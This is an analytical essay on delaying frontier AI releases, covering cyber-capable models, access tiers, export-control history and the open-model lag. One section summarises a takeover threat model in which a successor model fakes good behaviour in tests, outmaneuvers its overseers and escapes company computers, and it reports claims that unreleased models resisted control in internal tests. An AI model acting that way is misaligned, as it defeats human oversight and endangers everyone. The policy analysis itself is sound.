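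Some of the delay was normal, since most reports were still within the 90 days, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Giving more people a better tool for finding flaws does little for software whose maintainers are already overwhelmed, and reports of unpatched flaws give attackers a list of targets if they leak. In August Anthropic responded with $35 million in credits for open-source security (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)).

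Companies that repair their own code have moved faster, even with a model anyone could buy. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7. For them, having the staff and authority to make the changes mattered more than having the strongest model.

Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview scored highest on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic benchmarks of exploit development. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. These results support keeping Mythos from the public more than they support the claim that early access transformed defense, because an attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can often fix a flaw without one. Exploits do help defenders decide which flaws to fix first. The Firefox figures suggest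 some gain in finding flaws too, but one company's results aren't conclusive.

OpenAI's evidence is narrower but includes flaws that have been fixed. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. An attacker could have combined the two flaws. The researchers reported them to Google, which issued a fix. OpenAI also reported more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system and was still working with others to fix them.

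### Who gets to be a defender

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that selective access gives AI companies a new power over the security industry. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on which models they may use. Anthropic's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest security vendors, while smaller rivals had to wait. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), Helton, who tests companies' defenses by attacking them, described running into the safeguards on a public Claude model in April, when Mythos was available only to organizations Anthropic had picked.

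It makes sense to start with large companies because a fix to Windows or the iPhone protects hundreds of millions of people, and a large company can more easily secure its access. Anthropic estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. But in the same announcement, it said that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organizations had them at the time.

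The October tiers partly address the objection. An independent researcher can now apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in two days. Red Team Access remains closed to individuals, and a small testing firm without recognized credentials needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. These conditions are a reasonable way to screen out criminals, but established firms can meet them more easily.

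Anthropic has also tried to extend the benefits of Mythos 5 without widening access to the model. Since August, security companies have been building it into products that return only a result, such as a suggested patch, so a hospital can benefit without sending the model a request. This reaches far more defenders, but it also means more money depends on which vendors are chosen. Anthropic decides which products may use Mythos and sells its own scanner, Claude Security, so it has a commercial interest in what it presents as security decisions. An outside body could make these decisions instead, and Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organization might eventually run its wider work on software security.

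### What else a government might want

A government that helps decide who gets a model first can use that position for purposes other than defense. It could favor domestic companies over allied ones, and the order in which companies regained access to Mythos 5 had that effect. It could also use a delay to win concessions from a developer. TechSpot reported that the administration expected the slow release of GPT-5.6 to help intelligence agencies spot threats before hostile governments could use the model. Those agencies also break into foreign computers, and unpatched flaws help them do it.

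The June 2 order raises this conflict because it creates a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has agreed to take part. The clearinghouse will help with the backlog that Glasswing exposed if it quickly passes flaws to the people who can repair them. But if agencies can hold some back, defenders will have helped supply them with flaws to use in attacks. There is no public evidence that agencies have held any back, and a fixed deadline for telling the software's maker would guard against it.

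These risks are a reason to bind the government to published rules, but not to exclude it. Officials know about attacks that companies cannot see, and a developer that tests its own safeguards has a motive to conclude they are good enough. Anthropic wants Congress or regulators to write the process into binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. Such rules could tie any delay to a specific dangerous ability, limit how long the delay lasts and require the government to give reasons. The voluntary framework has the 30-day limit, but that limit no longer applied when the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, because the model was already on sale.

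## The case against keeping outsiders behind

Proposals to hold models back depend on the assumption that people lose little by waiting. Some critics dispute this for everyone outside the leading companies, and others dispute it for countries that are not rivals of the United States.

### Open models and "digital feudalism"

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI published gpt-oss, Ben Brooks observed that American companies were converging on an unannounced policy of releasing open weights only for models behind the frontier and keeping frontier models closed. Meta, long the main American champion of open weights, had delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep future models closed because of "novel safety concerns". In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Brooks argues against letting this policy become the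 norm.

Brooks accepts much of the case for closed models, including that open weights are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. He also grants that OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters and access limits measurably lower risk. But he objects to the standard of evidence, arguing that a risk estimate should reflect how confident its makers are, as well as how likely and how severe the harm is. He concludes that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. He thought the evidence of 2025 fell well short of this standard. That year's *International AI Safety Report* found that experts disagreed about whether people might lose control of advanced AI, and could not determine whether AI would help attackers more than defenders.

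The cheaper measures Brooks has in mind are taken by people who can stop a model's use from leading to harm. Banks can block a criminal's payment, and gene-synthesis companies can refuse an order. Toner wants similar defenses but wants time to build them before the weights are released, while Brooks treats them as a reason not to wait.

He also thinks precaution hurts open developers most, because companies that cannot control who uses their models will struggle to comply with licensing rules and export controls or to limit their liability for what users do. Laws often exempt small models but not those near the frontier, so developers face the legal risk just when their open models become competitive.

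He argues that the result would be "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to automate their work with tools rented from a few companies. They could not inspect a rented model for hidden faults, retrain it for their own purposes or keep their data from its owner. By then, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

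Brooks proposes that instead of imposing a lag, governments learn to monitor AI and spot new risks, fill gaps in existing law and pay for better evaluations. If necessary, they could require frontier developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a body such as the UK AI Security Institute, and document why they decided to publish. He does not specify who could stop a release if the evaluators found something alarming.

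The best reply to Brooks is that nobody can undo a release of open weights. Demanding confident evidence makes sense for products that a regulator can withdraw once the evidence appears. For open weights, the most convincing evidence would be an attack, and by then copies would be too widely spread to recall. It is therefore reasonable to delay a release on less certain evidence, particularly when the delay can end at any time.

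Some of the evidence has also changed since Brooks wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Eight months later, Anthropic and its partners were using Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious software flaws. Brooks's standard could now justify holding back the strongest weights because of the hacking risk. The evidence on pathogens remains less direct.

A short lag would also preserve most of what he values. A hospital can inspect, retrain and privately run a model that is four months old. Outside researchers would lose the most, because they could not examine the newest models' weights until businesses already depended on them. The feudalism argument is stronger if the lag grows to several years, or if the newest models become so much better that nobody can compete without them. Even then, Brooks concedes, only a few firms may be able to afford to train frontier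 models, and those firms may not keep giving the models away.

France's AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, made a similar complaint in *Dependence Day?* (2026), after Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026. The council warned that AI was turning from a mass-market commodity into a scarce resource held by a handful of actors, and that less open-source AI would make independent audits harder. It also said a revived "existential risk" narrative was being used to justify locking down advanced models, but that doesn't fit the June order, which was about hacking.

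### The gap between internal and public models

Brooks wants people to have the weights. A researcher at the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, would settle for letting the public use the newest models at all, even through an API. The researcher's post, *Beware delaying public deployment*, appeared in June 2026, when Mythos Preview was still closed to the public and Fable 5 was offline. It offers a tentative argument about AI takeover, in which a system pursuing its own goals, or those of a few people, seizes control. In simplified form, the steps are:

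1. A company finishes a model and uses it internally, where it does AI research before the public can use it.
2. The model helps to build a stronger successor.
3. The company releases the successor. If it has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does. Otherwise the company also uses it for research, and the cycle begins again.

The catastrophe happens at the third step, but the researcher thinks it would be too late to test each model before release and hold it back until it passes, because the model that does the research largely determines its successor's goals. A successor strong enough to take over might also fake good behavior in tests, outmaneuver the people trying to contain it or escape from the company's computers. Competition would push the company to release such a useful model, and a thief could steal the weights and release them anyway.

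In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, with goals its makers did not intend. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. Its descendant kills humanity in 2030, but people needed to intervene before the leaders started deferring.

Delaying release widens the gap between what companies have and what everyone else can see. The researcher fears that society will then react too late and that power will concentrate in a few hands. Outsiders would also lose access to AI tools that might prevent a disaster, such as those for safety research or for helping people coordinate. Programs like Project Glasswing probably miss most of the benefits of wider release because they do little to show the public what AI can do.

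The researcher therefore recommends not delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Once a model can nearly or fully automate AI research, the company should release it before using it for that research. Anthropic instead began using an early version of Mythos internally on February 24, six weeks before the first outside partners got access and 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5. The researcher would have released Mythos soon after training, because the risk of global catastrophe from a model at that level seemed low.

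The same worry applies to laws that impose duties when a model is released. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report, including an assessment of catastrophic risks, before they deploy a frontier model publicly. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations and risk mitigation for the European market. The researcher suspects that such rules could do net harm if they delay a model's public release without slowing its internal use, but is "far from confident".

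The researcher concedes that delay probably reduces the danger of misuse by people in the near term, but finds the effect unclear over roughly one to five years, because gradual releases reveal new risks and let more defenders prepare. In the long run, if the main danger is weapons that a future superintelligence invents, the researcher thinks delay is probably harmful, because safety would then depend on how well society had handled the whole transition.

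The researcher calls faster AI research "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. Competitors could use a public model to automate their own research, or distill it by training their own models on its outputs. Either would bring powerful AI sooner and shrink the leader's head start. The researcher guesses that the benefits still outweigh this, and suggests safeguards that block requests for frontier AI research, like those Anthropic has begun to use. But these safeguards would partly defeat the purpose of public release, because the one ability they withhold from the public is the one that makes internal use dangerous in this argument.

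The researcher also allows, in discussing misuse, that a strict lag might be the best protection. Developers would delay each release until it would not advance the public frontier, and would keep a wide gap between internal and public models to give defenders the largest possible advantage. This would take discipline and cost a lot of money. Society might also be less prepared if public models later improved in one jump rather than steadily.

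This is a major concession from an opponent of delay, but the rule as stated could not work if every leading developer followed it, because the public frontier would stop moving. Somebody would have to decide how far behind the internal models a release could safely be. The rule would also help defenders only if they had vetted access to the stronger models.

By November 2026, the gap the researcher feared was apparently wide. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and the sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models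 for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

The sources did not say how large the gap was. But the claim does not rest on anonymous sources alone, because an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Lags measured between public models, such as the four months that Mozilla reported for open weights, therefore understate how far outsiders are behind the best models.

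This reporting strengthens the researcher's diagnosis but not the case for quicker release. If a company cannot control a model in its own tests, releasing it to millions of people adds to the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. The researcher's recommendation permits such delays if development and internal use slow down too.

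Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but they mostly cannot see how it uses the model internally. A government that can delay only the release must decide whether that is better than nothing. It probably is, at least for some months, when the danger is a criminal with a hacking tool. The researcher agrees about the near term and also thinks that delaying release might be a step toward slowing internal use.

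A company can also inform the public without releasing its model. People learned a great deal about Anthropic's unreleased model from the Riemann proof, and they would learn more if the company regularly published its internal test results. Such disclosure would address the danger that society is caught unawares, but it would do little about concentrated power, because the company would still be the only one using the model.

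### Allies and other countries that are not rivals

The June order against Anthropic made no exception for allies. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The European Union had to negotiate with the White House instead of with Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the European Commission, replied that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The Commission warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners.

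Not all Europeans had wanted these models. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* recounts a debate in May in which the Czech Green Markéta Gregorová urged the EU to get Mythos "at any cost", while Elena Kountoura of the Left group said that models with offensive hacking skills "must not be freely accessible without supervision". Another member of the Parliament, Aura Salla, argued that Europe was better off without them.

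The European Commission responded formally on July 7 with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission complained that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determined whether Europeans could use frontier models. It accepted that developers may be justified in limiting access on safety grounds, but objected that they often do not explain their criteria. It planned to publish a Blueprint by the end of 2026 setting out who in Europe should qualify for access to models with advanced hacking skills, and what the EU would do if a company or foreign government withdrew that access. It would also explore buying access jointly with member states.

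The Blueprint will not bind developers, so it cannot stop another cutoff. The Commission estimates that building a European alternative would cost hundreds of billions of euros. Two funding pledges it cited total €300 million, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

European leaders have since given mixed signals about whether the EU needs its own frontier models. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe could get the most value from the technology without developing it. In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, Soares and Jahangir (2026) called this a major shift from 2025. On November 30, the EU's envoy for industrial AI said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

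Britain's second dispute with Washington was over testing. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for an American review before giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It had dropped the request by October 11, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph. The request would have delayed the testers who had made progress toward a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, the kind of weakness that worried Washington.

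India had been trying to get Mythos since the spring. Its finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the challenge from the model "unprecedented", according to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*. After the June order, the Indian government asked its policy institute, NITI Aayog, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy (The Free Press Journal's *Govt to double down on indigenous AI infra development*). The US then assured India of continued access. OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) records Indian fears that a sudden cutoff could paralyze public utilities and financial systems.

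In July, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said the government was still negotiating for Mythos. Its computer emergency team had set up a "war room" to search for software flaws with other models, which offered an estimated 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities (*India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026)). By November, officials were considering whether to tell critical government departments to avoid foreign frontier models entirely. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) quotes one as saying that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of the leading ones. Neither report explains how anyone measured these percentages, so they are weak evidence of how far behind India is.

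Some Indian business leaders called for sovereign frontier models, but Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, thought India should concentrate on applications, according to Outlook Business' *US blocks foreign access to advanced AI models*. The scholars Kapoor and Zutshi argued that India cannot rely only on partnerships with AI companies, because the companies must obey their own government.

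Many countries had reached a similar conclusion before June. A researcher writing in Lawfare counted roughly 40 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 2024 and nearly 130, in more than 50 countries, by January 2026. The order may have made such projects more urgent, but the trend had already begun.

Afek Shamir of RAND Europe, a research institute, gives the strongest reason to think the June order did allies little harm. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), written a week after the order, he correctly predicted that Washington would soon restore access. Most European businesses did not need Fable 5, since GPT-5.5 was still available and open models were only months behind. Many companies choose cheaper Chinese models over the best American ones anyway. India's war room also suggests defenders can do useful work with weaker models.

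Shamir made an exception for cyber defense, where he considered frontier access essential. He also thought the economic harm would compound if the restrictions lasted and the gap between American models and the alternatives grew. He didn't expect either to happen soon, but the reports of much stronger unreleased models make a wider gap more plausible than it looked in June.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, call this gap the "frontier premium". If progress is fast and the premium large, they expect Washington to restrict the best systems more aggressively, dividing the world into AI haves and have-nots. They advise smaller powers to secure a position in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. The Netherlands has such a position in chipmaking machines.

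Shamir would add data centers, because American companies are short of computing power and Europe could host it. One of his readers objected that the June order bound Anthropic itself, so it would have applied wherever the servers were. That is a good objection to relying on location, but hosting could still make a cutoff more expensive for American companies, giving them a stronger reason to lobby against it.

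IPPR's *Locked in*, a British think-tank report from November 2026, recommends that the UK pool capabilities with other middle powers, since it is unlikely to control a chokepoint alone. The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the idea that Europe must bargain for American models at all. Her *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) calls tying European industry to American laboratories a recipe for further capture. Her position is easier to defend while the frontier premium is small. If the premium grows, European companies that refuse the best models could fall behind foreign competitors that use them.

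Allies have a stronger complaint about how Washington made the decision than about how far behind it left them. A power company can plan around a published six-month delay, but not around an order that takes effect the same day and has no end date. Published rules would fix that problem, but they could still treat allies unequally. Shamir notes that the AI Diffusion rule's list of favored allies left out much of eastern Europe.

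## Earlier limits that moved with the technology

In 2026, some allies asked Washington for published rules like those it once had for computers. In the 1990s, the US government published a limit on how powerful a computer American companies could sell to countries such as China without a license, and raised it as computers improved. Officials also followed an unwritten margin for chipmaking machines, and Taiwan limited what its chipmakers could build in China.

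### The computer threshold

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control supercomputer exports together. At first they used a list of the ten or so fastest models. American manufacturers complained that the terms were unpublished and the decisions arbitrary, and in 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance limit, as Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) recount in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study that the Commerce Department funded.

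The limit was set in composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). This measure combined the speed of a computer's processing elements, the length of the numbers they worked on and, to a lesser extent, how fast data moved inside the machine. It did not account for software. Today's TPP is simpler but also rates the hardware's peak performance, whether or not a buyer can reach it in practice.

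| Date | Limit (Mtops) | Increase on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| Just before January 2002 | 85,000 | 57 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The last two figures come from GAO's *Export Controls*, an August 2002 report on the computer limit. GAO counted seven revisions since 1993, most of them in the final two years. The seven revisions together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold, doubling it about every ten months on average.

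The outsiders were mainly rival states and countries suspected of spreading weapons technology. By 2002 the government had sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe, Japan and most other regions needed no license, while the limit applied to countries such as China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Iran, Iraq and North Korea could buy essentially nothing.

### Setting the limit between two bounds

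Goodman and colleagues wanted a repeatable way to choose the number. They started from three premises, all of which must hold to justify the limit: some problems of great importance to national security need very powerful computers, some hostile countries have the scientists and armed forces to work on those problems, and governments can control the computers.

Their lower bound was the most powerful computer that governments could no longer keep from anyone. They judged whether a machine could be controlled by its size, age and price, how many the maker had sold, whether it sold through dealers, and whether owners could add processors themselves. Companies cannot track tens of thousands of small machines sold through dealers. As a rule of thumb, the researchers assumed that a workstation, a powerful desktop-class computer, became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, because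 by then a second-hand market had formed. If a hostile country already had a more powerful computer, that would set the lower bound instead. They therefore measured the margin from what outsiders could already get, not from the best American computer.

Military uses set the upper bound on the limit. For each use, the researchers asked the people who did the work how powerful a machine they needed at minimum. A code-breaker who needs a key within 24 hours, for instance, has little use for a machine that takes a month. If the government set its limit above the minimum for a use, outsiders could get machines powerful enough for it.

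In mid-1995 the lower bound stood at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. One group of military research uses began at about 7,000, and a group of operational uses, such as defending ships against cruise missiles, began at about 10,000. The limit then in force, 1,500, was far too low to enforce, but a limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would have satisfied all three premises. The researchers expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. By then it would have passed both groups of uses, so no limit could protect them, and only new, more demanding uses would justify keeping one. The researchers recommended a review at least every 12 months.

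President Clinton announced major changes to the controls in October 1995. *Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for them, according to Georgia Tech's page on the study. In a follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer found the controls still viable but "much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to find uses that were extremely important, within a hostile country's reach and dependent on computers that governments could still control.

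The lower bound applies fairly well to AI chips. Few companies make them and they are expensive, so governments have a better chance of tracking them than they had with workstations, though the chips are small and smugglers already move them. The upper bound is harder to apply. An aircraft designer could name the computer the job required, but no single chip is the minimum for a dangerous AI model, since developers can use more chips instead of better ones.

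### Clusters and early increases

The Mtops limit applied to one computer at a time, and buyers could join several together. In 1995, Goodman and colleagues already considered most clusters, groups of ordinary workstations linked by a network, to be uncontrollable, because the parts were on open sale and anyone could download the linking software free. They still gave clusters little weight, because the networks were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a more tightly built machine. Clusters did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but badly on weather prediction, where the processors must keep exchanging results. For a considerable number of uses, though, about 16 workstations could match a more integrated computer.

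By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Sixteen of the fastest together reached, on paper, the 2002 limit of 190,000 Mtops. One alone exceeded the 10,000 Mtops at which the 1995 study had placed the operational military uses.

Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. The State Department told GAO in 2002 that governments could no longer control high-performance computing effectively, because countries could link machines together. A Defense Department analysis had concluded the previous October that a cluster was not comparable to a single powerful computer. Both could be right, because clusters handled some tasks well and others badly, but a limit on single machines could not account for that difference.

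Clusters are a bigger problem for AI because developers routinely train their largest models on them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) quotes an estimate that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s, an export version of Nvidia's H100, to do the work of 1,000 H100s. Needing more chips raises the cost of training but doesn't prevent it. The computer controls did not cap a country's total, as Moolenaar and others now propose to do for chips.

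GAO also found that the limit had risen too early. By law, the president had to report to Congress on whether foreign companies already sold computers between the old and new limits, what military uses these had, and how those uses would affect national security. The report on the January 2002 increase predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available early that year and named ten companies as makers. By May, only Unisys was making one. A coalition of computer makers had asked for the increase, and officials relied on what the industry told them and did little to analyze the military uses or their effect on national security.

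The policy's effect on China's lag in computing is unknown. The Defense Department had not completed the security studies Congress ordered, and GAO reported that the government could not monitor how buyers in China used many of the computers. GAO also warned that the increase would give countries of concern machines they had struggled to build themselves. Companies profit from each increase, so a rolling threshold that depends on their forecasts is likely to move ahead of the technology.

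### Two generations behind in chipmaking

For chipmaking machines, officials followed an unwritten practice that aimed to keep Chinese chipmakers at least two generations, or three to four years, behind the world's best commercial factories. Two senior officials, one at Commerce and one at Defense, described this practice to GAO auditors in March 2001, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), an April report on China's chip industry with the same main title as the one on computers. The Commerce, Defense and State departments later denied that this was policy, but in the same comments Commerce acknowledged that it limited "certain exports" to two generations behind.

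Each new generation of chips shrinks feature size, the width of a chip's smallest parts, by about 28%. In 1986 Chinese factories worked at 5 microns (millionths of a meter) and American ones at 1 micron, a gap of about five generations, or seven to ten years. By 2002 they worked at 0.18 and 0.13 microns, a gap of one generation, or two years or less. Judging by GAO's figures for the years between, the gap first widened to more than six generations and then shrank to about three and a half, two and one, although officials meant to hold it at two.

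The main reason was that other countries sold what the United States withheld. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that exchanged information on sensitive exports, gave no member a veto over another's sales, and the United States was the only member concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. In May 1998 Washington refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a machine to a Chinese research institute, and the German company Aixtron sold the institute equivalent equipment. In 2001 the Californian company ETEC lost an order from SMIC, a new Shanghai chipmaker, because of a slow license review, and SMIC bought from a Swedish supplier instead. The Commerce Department later approved the sale of a more advanced ETEC machine to SMIC.

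Foreign companies also built factories in China, and all eight of its newest major plants had foreign owners or partners, including Motorola, Philips and NEC. American officials enforced the margin loosely. From 1997 to 2000 they denied only 0.4%, by value, of the equipment that companies applied to export, and in five years they made no visits to check how Chinese factories were using it. Engineers could also adjust machines designed for 0.25 to 0.18 micron to work at 0.18 to 0.13, so an equipment margin can shrink after the sale. Lind and Mastanduno describe a recent parallel, in which SMIC used an older type of lithography machine to make 7- and 5-nanometer chips.

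Officials measured the margin from the commercial state of the art, which was also a poor guide to the military danger because weapons used much older chips. The F-22, then the US Air Force's newest fighter, relied on an Intel processor with 0.8-micron features, at least four generations behind what Chinese factories could make. Even a perfectly enforced two-generation margin would have let China make better chips than the F-22's, although GAO's experts doubted that China's defense industry could turn good parts into reliable weapons. AI is different because the strongest models need enormous amounts of computing, and their developers buy the newest chips they can get.

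The practice still matters directly for AI because the same kinds of machine make AI chips. The suppliers are again in several countries, though the US government has persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict some sales. In January 2002, the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association testified that the controls were not meeting the two-generation objective but still hampered American suppliers. Two decades later, Sullivan abandoned that objective in favor of the largest possible lead.

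### Taiwan's plants abroad

Taiwan's margin applies to its own companies, above all TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. In 2002 Taiwan allowed them to build plants in mainland China that used older, eight-inch silicon wafers, provided the chips had features no smaller than 0.25 micron. It later loosened this to 0.18 micron. By 2016, when it approved a more modern TSMC plant in Nanjing, it had replaced the fixed limit with a requirement that the process there be at least one generation behind the newest in Taiwan. The Nanjing plant started making 16-nanometer chips in 2018, the year TSMC began mass-producing 7-nanometer chips at home, so the lag was about two generations.

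Taiwan's government has since applied the idea to every country. In November 2025 officials described an "N-2" rule, under which TSMC may use abroad only processes at least two generations behind its best in Taiwan. The rule covers even the United States, Taiwan's main protector. Taiwan's aim with allies is different from its aim with China. It wants to keep the most advanced factories on the island and to keep other countries interested in defending them.

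TSMC's newest processes have stayed in Taiwan, but the rule may have had little to do with it. The company's main research staff work there, and it has good reason to start each new process close to them. The early rule for China also had an obvious gap, because it limited Taiwanese companies but experienced managers could work for someone else. GAO's table of China's newest plants lists SMIC as the most advanced, at 0.18 micron, with Taiwanese managers and international money. That was one generation ahead of what Taipei then let Taiwanese companies make on the mainland. China Business Intelligence's *Technology Transfer from Taiwan to China* reports that the "substantial leakage" of technology to China unsettled both Taipei and Washington.

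Of these precedents, Taiwan's present rule is the closest to ITIF's proposed waiting period for chips and to xAI's practice of publishing models after newer ones replace them. All three measure the margin from the supplier's own best product, so they keep outsiders behind the frontier only while that supplier leads. If a competitor abroad caught up with TSMC, foreign customers could buy the newest chips from that competitor regardless of Taiwan's rule.

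### Keeping allies in line

Before Wassenaar, the United States and its allies had a stricter arrangement, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). From 1949 to 1994 its members, which included Japan and most NATO countries, agreed on lists of technology to keep from the Soviet bloc. Members could ask for exceptions, and by the 1970s they made thousands of requests a year. Lind and Mastanduno describe how one country's leniency spread to others. Toshiba refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines until it learned that French companies were selling similar ones. It then sold them too, with a Norwegian partner, and Soviet shipyards used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers.

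The United States could also punish allied companies directly, because it claimed authority over foreign products that contained American technology. It did so after Poland declared martial law in 1981, to obstruct a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to honor their contracts despite the sanctions, which had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. Similar rules now reach foreign chips and chipmaking machines. They are more powerful than the pipeline rules because almost every chip factory uses some American tools or software, but they give foreign manufacturers a reason to design products without American parts.

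It is hard to tell how much the controls contributed to the Western lead. The Defense Department official who ran the American controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to a lead of two to five years in electronics, though he had an interest in believing they worked. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology, much of it by spies, had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, point out that the overall gap did not close when Washington relaxed its controls in 1969, or after it tightened them again ten years later. They think the Soviet economy was mostly to blame, because its factories could not absorb the technology that agents and buyers brought home. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign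 technology, so the Cold War record probably makes controls look more effective than they would be against China.

Lind and Mastanduno also expect it to be harder to hold allies together now. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding minerals that their factories need. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from China. CoCom's decisions bound all its members at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with one government at a time. Chinese companies have stockpiled chips and machines in the months between an American announcement and an allied one.

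Allies cooperated best in the 1960s, when the list of controlled goods was short. The list tended to grow because ordinary technology has military uses and no politician wanted to look soft on Moscow. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that were on sale all over the world. A threshold that rises on schedule counters this tendency by releasing old products without an argument over each one. Allied companies then have to withhold only their newest products from the rival, which their governments accept more easily than an embargo that keeps widening.

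This reasoning applies to chips and chipmaking machines, which come mostly from the United States and its allies, but not to open weights, because many of the strongest open models come from the rival.

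## How fast the lag shrinks

On December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored as high as the best closed model had 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Other estimates from 2026 range from a few weeks to ten months, mainly because researchers choose different tests and count the time differently. In chips, Huawei remains years behind Nvidia.

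The lag between open and closed models measures how far the general public is behind the frontier, while the lag between Chinese and American models measures how far behind a rival state is. The two lags are similar because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open weights, and headlines often treat them as the same. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* did this with Mozilla's figure. But Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, so a government department or company that refuses to use Chinese weights is about three months further behind the frontier than one that accepts them.

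### Months and points

The lag in months is the time since a closed model first scored at least as high as the open model. The score gap is the best closed model's score today minus the best open model's. The two measures stop changing in proportion whenever closed models start improving faster or slower.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek-V2, an open model from May 2024, scored 125, one point below GPT-4, which was then 14 months old, and three below GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that month. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points but only four months. They were much closer in months than DeepSeek-V2 had been, even though they were much further behind in points.

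Closed models improved little just after GPT-4. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that OpenAI built GPT-4's first successors to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. A small gap in points therefore meant a long lag in time. From 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average, so even a large gap in points meant a lag of only a few months.

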